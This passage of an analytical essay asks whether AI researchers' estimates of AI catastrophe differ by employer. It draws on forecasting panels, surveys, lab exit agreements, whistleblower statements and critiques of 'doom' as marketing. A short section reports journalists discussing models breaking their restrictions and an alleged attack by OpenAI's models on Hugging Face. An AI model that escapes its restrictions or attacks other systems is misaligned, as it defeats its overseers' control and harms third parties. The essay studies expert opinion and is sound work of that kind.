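After the first three waves, the Institute compared each group of experts with each of the others on every forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster or slower AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about one in twenty. The Institute concluded that the groups largely expect the same future, and that its results cast doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI while employees of AI companies expect rapid gains.

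This conclusion is roughly right but slightly too simple. Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results in 408 comparisons, 12 fewer than the 32 found. That excess is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people answer many questions and someone who expects fast progress on one will tend to expect it on others. But groups of about sixty people can differ by a fair amount without the difference being statistically significant. The results fit small differences between groups as well as they fit none, but they fit large, consistent differences poorly.

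Individual experts disagreed much more than the groups did. The most optimistic quarter of experts predicted that drugs discovered by AI would make up 50% or more of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter predicted 10% or less. Big differences between groups were also detectable in the panel. The general public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of forecasts and more on 21%, though over a thousand members of the public took part, which made smaller differences detectable than in a comparison between two groups of experts.

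The heads of frontier labs expected much faster progress than the panel's median expert. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in January 2025 that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. But the industry professionals on the panel gave answers much like those of the economists and professors. Perhaps chief executives expect faster progress than their staff do, or perhaps most of the industry professionals worked outside the frontier labs. Only 20 of the original 76 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly makes chips.

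### From forecasts of progress to forecasts of catastrophe

The comparisons between groups were about how fast AI would advance and spread, not how dangerous it would be. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked the panel about catastrophe in the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and asked how likely AI was to cause one in each of two scenarios. In the first, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the second, it can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks.

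| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute's account of the wave doesn't break these medians down by group. A supporter of the view could still argue that the groups should broadly agree about catastrophe, because they broadly agreed about the speed of progress in the earlier waves and the experts' estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on speed.

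If the slow and rapid worlds were the only possibilities, and everyone put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one, a group that gave the rapid world a 20% chance should put the overall risk at 3.6%. A group that gave it a 60% chance should put the overall risk at 6.8%. Even this wide disagreement about speed would leave the two groups only about three points apart. If everyone accepts the same risk for each world, the near-agreement that the Institute found on speed rules out a large gap in estimates of catastrophe.

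But nobody has checked whether groups that agree about progress also agree about risk. Two groups might both expect rapid progress but disagree about whether companies will keep control of the resulting systems. The disagreement between MIRI and most of the field has a lot to do with how hard it is to make powerful AI do what people want, which questions about drug sales or working hours don't measure. The ninth wave's catastrophe forecasts could reveal such a disagreement if the Institute published them by group. Until then, LEAP is good evidence that expectations of progress vary little with employer, but only suggestive evidence about risk.

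### Support for slowing down

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, published by the news site Digital Journal on 7 November. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

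The AI Impacts survey is a rough baseline. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose "somewhat slower" or "much slower", 27% chose the current speed, and 39% chose a faster rate. A rise from about a third to more than half in three years would be a big change of opinion. However, asking what would make people optimistic differs from asking what they favour, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers.

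If unease is this common, it can't be limited to the staff of a few worried nonprofits, which is consistent with the view that employer makes little difference but doesn't establish it. In a sample with three academics for every company researcher, if 60% of the academics and 30% of the company researchers supported slowing down, overall support would be 52.5%, a majority despite the 30-point gap between the groups. Support for slowing down also isn't an estimate of risk. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may think that is high enough to justify a pause, while another who puts it at 20% may oppose one because they think it would let someone less careful take the lead.

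### Industry and the frontier labs

The main objection to all of this evidence is that "industry" includes companies other than the frontier labs. Readers of these surveys most want to know the estimates of frontier lab staff, because they are the people most likely to have built the AI if it does cause a catastrophe. The AI Impacts survey mixes their answers with those of researchers at every other company.

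The median of a large group reveals little about a small group within it. When Grace and colleagues asked about AI's long-run effects, 42% of people put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and 38% put it at 10% or above. If industry researchers outside frontier labs answered with the same spread, lab researchers who all answered 50% could make up about 19% of the whole industry group before its median reached 10%. If they made up a tenth of the group, the median would almost certainly still be 5%. Lab researchers who all answered 0% could make up about 13% of the group before the median dropped below 5%. Industry and academia could therefore have equal medians even if nearly all lab staff were very worried, or if they saw no danger at all.

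The sampling method adds to the problem. Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published papers in 2022, and O'Donovan and colleagues invited researchers who had posted preprints. An engineer who spent the year training a commercial model and published nothing would not have been invited to either survey. Lab researchers who publish may differ in outlook from colleagues who don't, and a survey of authors can't show whether they do.

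LEAP does better here, since about a quarter of its original industry group worked for one of the five leading companies that the Institute names. But even if those 20 people gave answers that averaged 20 percentage points higher than the rest of the group's, the group's average would rise by only about five points. Individual answers to these questions vary so much that a five-point difference could easily be mistaken for noise.

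Supporters of the view can fairly reply that no large survey has shown that lab staff differ. The six OpenAI researchers in Bensinger's survey had a median of 26% on his second question, close to the 30% for all his respondents. The interviews published in March 2026 suggest that lab staff take rapid progress more seriously than academics do, but the interviews include no numerical estimates of the risk. With so little evidence, it's reasonable to assume that lab researchers resemble other AI researchers until someone shows otherwise, but less reasonable to conclude this from the matching 5% medians.

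The large surveys also don't show the gap between MIRI and nearly everyone else, because no survey of thousands of AI authors has a category in which MIRI's staff would be visible. Their results are therefore not evidence for or against that gap. The views do conflict over the frontier labs, and the large surveys could have provided more information about those labs with little extra work. Grace and colleagues had already looked up where hundreds of the people they invited worked, in order to sort them into industry and academia. They could also have recorded which of them worked at a frontier lab, although with a group that small they would have had to take care that nobody could be identified.

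## The view that employers' interests shape what researchers say

People who hold this view think that a researcher's willingness to give an honest estimate depends partly on who pays them, so even a survey that singled out frontier lab staff might not reveal what they believe. An engineer with shares in an AI company, a nonprofit researcher whose donors worry about AI and a professor with sceptical colleagues might all privately put the chance of catastrophe at 10% but report three different numbers. Part of any gap between employers would then reflect differences in candour. Equal medians wouldn't show that the groups agree, because the same pressures could also hide a real difference.

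The view is hard to test because critics' accusations, taken together, can explain almost any survey result. Critics accuse company staff of both understating and exaggerating the danger, nonprofit staff of exaggerating it, and academics mostly of understating it. Each accusation therefore needs its own evidence.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

The first argument that company staff understate the risk is financial. Willison (2024) quotes a May 2024 report by Kelsey Piper of Vox on the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the part of their shareholding they had already earned. That equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

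OpenAI retreated within days. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents and that he hadn't known about it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company promised not to cancel vested equity and said it would remove the language from its exit paperwork. It also released former staff from their promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

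One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million at risk. On 4 June 2024 he and twelve other current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies. They argued that whistleblower laws didn't help much because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks the employees feared were not yet regulated.

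They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to drop any ban on risk-related criticism, and never to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

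The signatures are more relevant to surveys than the demands are. Seven of the thirteen people gave their names. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and the only current lab employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. That is good evidence that OpenAI's staff in 2024 feared the consequences of public criticism. But they still stated their opinions, and an anonymous survey would have given them the same protection. It also isn't clear that the exit agreement would have stopped a former employee from giving a pollster an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A forecast about AI in general doesn't disparage OpenAI, although someone with millions of dollars at stake might not want to take the risk.

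Legal protection has improved only slightly since then. California passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers in 2025, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). In August 2026, federal protection was still only a proposal.

OpenAI no longer threatens employees' vested equity, but employees can still fear for their jobs, and disputes over dismissals have continued. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that her former colleagues will draw their own conclusions. Koch (2026),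 in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took further firings as a warning against trusting the companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, so he has an interest here too. In November, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that Google DeepMind staff wanted release from their nondisclosure agreements to discuss AI risks publicly.

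### What Jacob Coxon said about senior staff

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he hears the same people express fear.

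A second insider, Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, made a claim that fits with this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If both men are right, some of the people who worry most about the danger give reporters the mildest account of it.

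However, Coxon named nobody and gave no figures, and people's fear doesn't show what probability they assign to catastrophe. An executive who puts the risk at 10% could honestly sound calm on television and frightened in private. Coxon was also describing what people tell journalists, who print names, rather than what they write in surveys. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses the forecast of extinction by 2030 but accepts that Coxon can testify to views that are common, though presumably not universal, inside the two companies. Most of that testimony must come from OpenAI, because Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for just four months.

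He also wrote that OpenAI's employees have not grasped how much is at stake, whereas Anthropic's understand the risks but feel locked in a race. This is one man's impression, but he worked at both companies, and none of the surveys described so far compares them.

Coxon told Mills that what sometimes feels like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China can help justify pushing ahead. If that is right, a company's interests can change what its staff believe as well as what they say. Promising survey respondents anonymity would not remove this influence on their beliefs, which is distinct from pressure on what they report.

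### Serving staff who gave a number

Within two hours of Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied under his own name that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Anna Wang, who moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, wrote that fears like Coxon's were common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes.

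Three weeks later, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more in a video and called that "ridiculously high". A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, describes the video.

Lab employees can give high estimates in public, at least at these companies and in that month. Hubinger's figure is more than double the 5% median among AI authors, even though it covers only ten years. He still had his job a week later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Amodei had himself given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. An Anthropic employee who gives a high estimate is therefore expressing a view similar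 to the chief executive's, so any pressure on estimates there may well push them up.

Researchers don't always go quiet when they change employer, either. Paul Christiano returned to OpenAI that same week as a board member. He wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of this in the very near term.

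The people who spoke selected themselves, so none of this shows how many of their colleagues agree. In a lab with 1,000 researchers, nine would post on X that the risk is 10% or more if 900 held that view and 1% of them were willing to post it, or if 90 held it and 10% were willing. Zeteo quoted nine people from across the industry, including Coxon, far fewer than had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July.

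Several of those who spoke also had less to lose than most. Hubinger and Marks work on safety at Anthropic, and teams like theirs exist because of high estimates of the risk. An engineer who sells the product to banks would risk more by speaking out. Nanda was not a typical employee either, since he signed the 2024 letter by name while every signatory then working at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected his video along with others, and a researcher who put the risk at one in a thousand would presumably not have volunteered. Staff in those videos said that the labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Such pressure does not depend on a contract, and it probably has the most effect on people who never speak up.

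The figures are lower bounds. Someone who privately believed 40% could truthfully say "more than 10%", and might well do so because it sounds alarming but not irrational. The September statements therefore rule out a general silence, but they are consistent with Coxon's claim that senior people soften their words.

### The charge that doom sells

Many people drew the opposite lesson from Hubinger's post. Axios reports that commentators treated it either as a communications disaster or as calculated fear marketing. Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public a few weeks later, at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. If the post was marketing, staff at AI companies have a reason to exaggerate the risk.

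The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that AI companies need vast sums of money before they have proved that their business works, and that only an immensely powerful technology could justify the expense. In his view, nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation, so a warning can be true, sincere and good advertising at once, "intentional or not".

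Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, borrows the word "criti-hype" from the scholar Lee Vinsel, who coined it for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour also explains why people who fear extinction would go on building AI. They tell themselves that if conscientious people don't build it, someone worse will. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise argues that predictions of catastrophe win press coverage and impress investors.

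Coxon anticipated this and wrote in his original thread, "This is not a marketing stunt." He told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would vest, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which would benefit if talk of catastrophe raised valuations across the industry. But he gave up a definite sum for a very speculative gain, so money is an unlikely motive. His colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would give up his own equity for a 1% better chance of survival, which may be sincere, but he did not have to give up anything to say it.

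In China, 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) reported a discussion in which TechCrunch journalists were similarly divided. Kirsten Korosec suggested that stories of models breaking their restrictions may unintentionally display the models' capability. Sean O'Kane thought the recent incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, looked too much like a loss of control to be polished publicity. Anthony Ha distinguished Coxon, who left his job over his opinion, from executives who talk about risk and stay.

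Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked several people who follow the industry whether predictions of doom help AI companies. An analyst at the ratings agency S&P said the end of civilisation didn't come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might help sales, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some of his peers feared a backlash in which the White House would take a stake and dilute their holdings.

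These are a few opinions, and nobody in the article measured an effect on a share price. Still, they cast some doubt on both charges against company staff, because if investors mostly ignore talk of extinction, employees who hold equity have little financial reason to overstate or understate the risk.

Reuters reported in late September that Anthropic planned to warn investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is hard to read as evidence of what the company's executives believe, because it could have come from the lawyers. Companies have to disclose the risks to their business before a share sale, and one that leaves out a danger its own staff discuss in public risks a lawsuit.

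The careful versions of the charge don't accuse researchers of lying. Jacobin grants that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Serazio's argument doesn't require them to be insincere. But if staff mean what they say, their survey answers are honest too, and the charge is then mainly about sorting, meaning which sincere people a company chooses to hire, promote and put in front of a camera, with perhaps some influence on their views. Deliberate exaggeration is also an unlikely explanation for anonymous survey data, because a high estimate that nobody can trace to an engineer does nothing noticeable for the value of her shares.

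### Nonprofits, their donors and the people who write the questions

An organisation that exists to reduce the risk of extinction from AI would lose its purpose, and probably its donors, if its staff decided that the risk was negligible. Critics see the same incentive in the movements that supply much of the money, including longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, and effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of automated systems, argues that both have attracted powerful supporters and outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley.

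The incentive is real, but it doesn't show that anyone's answers are false. People who think the risk is tiny are unlikely to apply to MIRI and could probably earn far more at a company, so self-selection alone could produce MIRI's high estimates. Some respondents may also have inflated their estimates somewhat, as Bensinger warned about his own survey. Nonprofits also have different interests. AlgorithmWatch concentrates on harms that AI is causing now, and a group like that has as much reason to play down the risk of extinction as MIRI has to play it up.

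The best-known complaint about nonprofit money is about the people who run surveys, not those who answer them. Grace and colleagues list Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the funders of their 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has also taken money from Effective Altruism Funds. Scientific American reported that, because of these links, some researchers suspected the effective altruism movement of influencing how the survey framed its questions on existential risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruists' campaigns on AI, told the magazine that more and more people were having second thoughts about letting the movement set the agenda.

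Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected to the choice of respondents because AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

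Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered the charge about funders in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She wrote that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone in particular. She added that much of the money goes to the respondents, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. She had also told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction from AI.

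Her point about easy money is weaker than she suggests. Money may be easy to find because donors who worry about AI like the questions she asks, and a donor doesn't need to pressure a researcher who already shares their interests.

She has better evidence that people sympathetic to the funders didn't dominate the survey. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, FHI, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some with no logos. Before reminders, 8% or 9% of recipients replied to each version. She says this was not a careful experiment, and similar response rates don't prove that the same sort of people replied. The 5% median among respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines is more persuasive, since they are unlikely to have filled in a long questionnaire out of zeal.

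This doesn't answer Dietterich, because a loaded question influences everyone who reads it. His objection about assumptions applies to some questions but not to the three on extinction, which ask about future AI advances or systems without requiring respondents to assume human-level machines. If the wording did push answers up, it presumably did so for company researchers and academics alike. The criticisms may therefore be a reason to distrust the 5%, but not to expect a false gap between employers.

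### Grants and reputation in universities

Professors generally have no lab equity to protect, but they still have to consider grant applications and their colleagues' opinions. These incentives differ between departments. Researchers at a centre that depends on donations from people worried about AI have a reason to give high estimates. Someone who applies for ordinary computer science grants gains nothing from a high estimate and may look naive for giving one.

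The AI Impacts survey gives some indication of how much that could matter. Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and only 17% said "not much" or "hardly at all". Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public. Even so, a lecturer who senses this attitude in the department would hesitate to admit to putting the chance of catastrophe at 30%, for fear of seeming not to understand the subject. The same fear could affect company researchers, who were also in the sample.

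Some academics are willing to risk their reputations. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell all endorsed the 2024 letter, and Hinton told the BBC the day after Coxon's resignation that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. But they are among the most famous people in the field, and their reputations can survive sounding alarmist. A junior researcher without a permanent post can't count on being treated as leniently.

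In the March 2026 interviews, academics described peer review as rewarding criticism. This fits the view that employers' interests shape what researchers say, but it fits equally well with academics sincerely believing less in rapid progress after careers spent among sceptics. Fear for one's reputation also depends on somebody finding out, and the AI Impacts data are anonymous. Academics and industry researchers both gave a median of 5%, so if such fears did lower academics' answers, either something lowered industry's answers by about as much or academics were more worried to begin with. That is possible, especially when so many people round to the same number, but it requires more assumptions than supposing that most respondents wrote what they thought.

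## Whether wording or field of research explains the gap

Staff at two employers can seem to disagree about the risk of catastrophe for reasons that have little to do with where they work. Surveyors may have asked the two groups different questions, or one employer may hire mostly safety researchers and the other mostly engineers.

### Two surveys of overlapping organisations

Two surveys sent nine months apart are the closest thing to a natural test of wording. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. Bensinger's survey followed in May 2021. Both went to MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy.

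The 2020 survey was mainly about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Respondents assumed that one had happened because of AI and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. Three involved AI systems with the wrong goals: a single hostile system that takes over the world, many systems that have learned to seek influence, and systems that pursue easily measured targets instead of what people care about. The other two were war and deliberate misuse. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The mean answer was 23% and the median was 10%.

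Answers to Bensinger's second question, about AI systems failing to do what their deployers intended, had a mean of 40% and a median of 30%. The 2020 question also covered misuse, war and a failure to make good use of AI, so its answers should have been at least as high if the two groups had held the same views.

Matching the questions more closely widens the gap. The median respondent in 2020 gave the three wrong-goals scenarios a combined 50%. Half of 10% is 5%, so the 2020 figure that corresponds to Bensinger's 30% is probably nearer 5% than 10%. This estimate is rough, because multiplying medians isn't exact and some of the "other scenarios" may also have involved wrong goals. Before seeing Bensinger's results, Sam Clarke, who helped run the 2020 survey, predicted a median of 5% for both questions, but the actual medians were 20% and 30%.

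The researchers who ran the two surveys suggested several explanations, starting with the definitions. "Existential catastrophe" may have made some respondents think only of extinction, even though the 2020 form defined it more broadly. Bensinger's phrase, a future with "drastically less" value than it could have had, describes an outcome that sounds more likely. The 2020 question may also have been narrower in practice than on paper, because the researchers' best guess was that few participants thought of the oddest cases it covered, such as a disaster that a well-behaved AI would have prevented.

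Another explanation is MIRI's share of the replies. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked there, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey. Leaving those five out lowers the mean of Bensinger's group from 37% to 28%, about two-thirds of the way to the 2020 mean. But it lowers the median only from 30% to 26%, far above the 2020 median of 10%. The very high answers from MIRI staff account for much of the difference in means but little of the difference in medians. Some of the 17 people who named no employer may also have worked at MIRI, but the 26% doesn't include them.

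The invitation lists also differed in which organisations they covered. Bensinger's included OpenAI and DeepMind, while the 2020 list included groups for which advanced AI was only one topic among several, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The 16 people from FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy had a median of 25% by themselves, so OpenAI's presence doesn't explain the higher answers. The additional groups on the 2020 list could have lowered that survey's median, but nobody outside the project can check, because its authors never published the answers by organisation.

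The answer format may also have mattered. Respondents in 2020 chose from a list of 33 probabilities between 0.0001% and 100%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger, who let people write any number, argued that such a list makes low answers look normal. Respondents to his own survey had a reason to give higher answers, since they knew he thought the risk was high and some had followed the argument that led to the survey. One 2020 respondent recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% when he expected respected colleagues to say 10%, though he gave his real estimate anyway.

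None of these explanations seems big enough to account for the gap alone, and nobody can say how much each contributed. But the two surveys' medians differ by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 between the medians for OpenAI and the university centres in Bensinger's survey.

The gap between MIRI and everyone else in Bensinger's survey can't come from a difference between surveys, because everyone answered the same two questions. Wording could still have contributed if people at different organisations read the questions differently, and some respondents commented that a stricter reading would have changed their answers. An FHI respondent who answered 50% to the second question wrote that the answer would be more like 15% on a narrow reading, and another at FHI would have gone from 56% to 38%. A MIRI respondent who answered 96% would have said about 85% if outcomes that reckless deployers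 didn't care to prevent were not counted as unintended. The stricter readings lower the estimates more at FHI than at MIRI, so clearer wording might well have widened the gap.

### How far wording moves the same population

The AI Impacts survey gives cleaner evidence because Grace and colleagues assigned different questions to respondents at random, so any difference larger than chance should come from the questions. The median was 5% among people asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, and 10% among the 661 people asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome.

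Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. People gave higher answers to the second question anyway, presumably because the more specific story was easier to imagine. Tim van Erven complained in Scientific American that the survey's questions named no mechanism. He may be right that this makes them poor questions, but the version that came closest to naming one got the higher answers.

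The doubled median makes the effect look bigger than it is, because so many people answer in round numbers. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 19.4%. The effect is probably real, since the medians were also 5% and 10% in the 2022 edition of the survey. It could explain a little of the difference between Bensinger's survey and the 2020 one, because Bensinger named a cause and the 2020 question didn't. But that difference is 17 points, much larger than the rise of about three points in the mean.

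Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take until machines had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and asked others how likely this was within a given number of years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years for a 50% chance, and the second group's implied a wait of 34. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

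Grace and colleagues cite a far more extreme case from *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, Karger's team first showed people the odds of some other events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of about 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

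The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show which change caused the difference. It also tested members of the public, most of whom had probably never estimated the probability of extinction. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training might keep their answers from shifting that much. This seems likely, because a researcher who has argued about P(doom) for years has a number ready and will give it in whatever format the survey uses.

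That difference could itself distort an employer gap, even when both groups answer the same question. Suppose that everyone at a nonprofit has a settled estimate of 10%, while the staff of a company have never thought about the matter and say 5% when asked for a percentage. If the survey instead shows everyone the odds of being struck by lightning, the nonprofit's staff still say 1 in 10, but the company's staff might say 1 in 100,000. The nonprofit's typical estimate would then be 10,000 times the company's instead of twice as high.

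### Safety researchers and everyone else

Some groups disagree even when the question is identical. In Karger and colleagues' tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events, gave 0.38%. Müller and Bostrom had earlier found a division between kinds of expert too. A survey that compares employers may be measuring differences like these.

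Field's survey mixes research area with employer by listing safety research as an alternative to academia and industry. He reports that 66.3% of his 111 respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% were something else. Those percentages match counts of 57, 14, 8 and 7, which add up to 86 rather than 111, presumably because some people dropped out before they reached the question about their work.

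Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average rating for five of them. In Field's survey, artificial general intelligence means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
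| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers scored 1.7 points lower than academics. Academics and the industry group differed by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, since the industry group had just 14 people. Industry respondents also disagreed more than any other group that safety work wastes time. In this survey, then, concern about catastrophe is much more closely related to researchers' field than to whether they work at a company or a university.

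The safety group is a weak basis for generalising, though. Its averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests it had only seven people. Most of them came from a single programme, the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded Field's research. People apply to such a fellowship because they already worry about AI, and they then spend their days with others who do, so the group's answers could reflect the fellowship as much as the views of safety researchers in general. Field also asked for levels of agreement rather than probabilities, so his results can't be converted into a P(doom) for any group.

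### Knowledge, thought and concern

Field attributes the disagreement to many experts not knowing the arguments. About 63% of his respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

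Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern as strong, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Much of that correlation could come from the few safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and reject the claim that the risks are overstated.

His survey also included a small experiment to test whether learning the arguments makes people worry. Each participant read one of four randomly chosen passages. One was by Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist who warns about AI, and another was a magazine article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different passages had similar effects. Familiarity may still matter, because reading an excerpt for five minutes is very different from working in a field for years.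 But the experiment is some evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the terms to them.

The AI Impacts survey, which had far more respondents, found a similar pattern. The median estimate for extinction was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues warn that causation could run either way, since people may think about AI risk because it already frightens them. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* argued that someone who expects advanced AI to be very far off has little reason to join the safety field, and that someone worried about present harms is more likely to call themselves an AI ethicist. People's beliefs therefore influence their field of research, and may influence their choice of employer too.

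### An employer gap without an employer effect

An invented example shows how a difference between fields can look like a difference between employers. Suppose all safety researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and all other AI researchers put it at 5%, wherever they work. Suppose also that a company and a nonprofit each employ 100 researchers.

| | Company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 10 people at 20% | 90 people at 20% |
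| Other AI research | 90 people at 5% | 10 people at 5% |
| Mean of all staff | 6.5% | 18.5% |
| Median of all staff | 5% | 20% |

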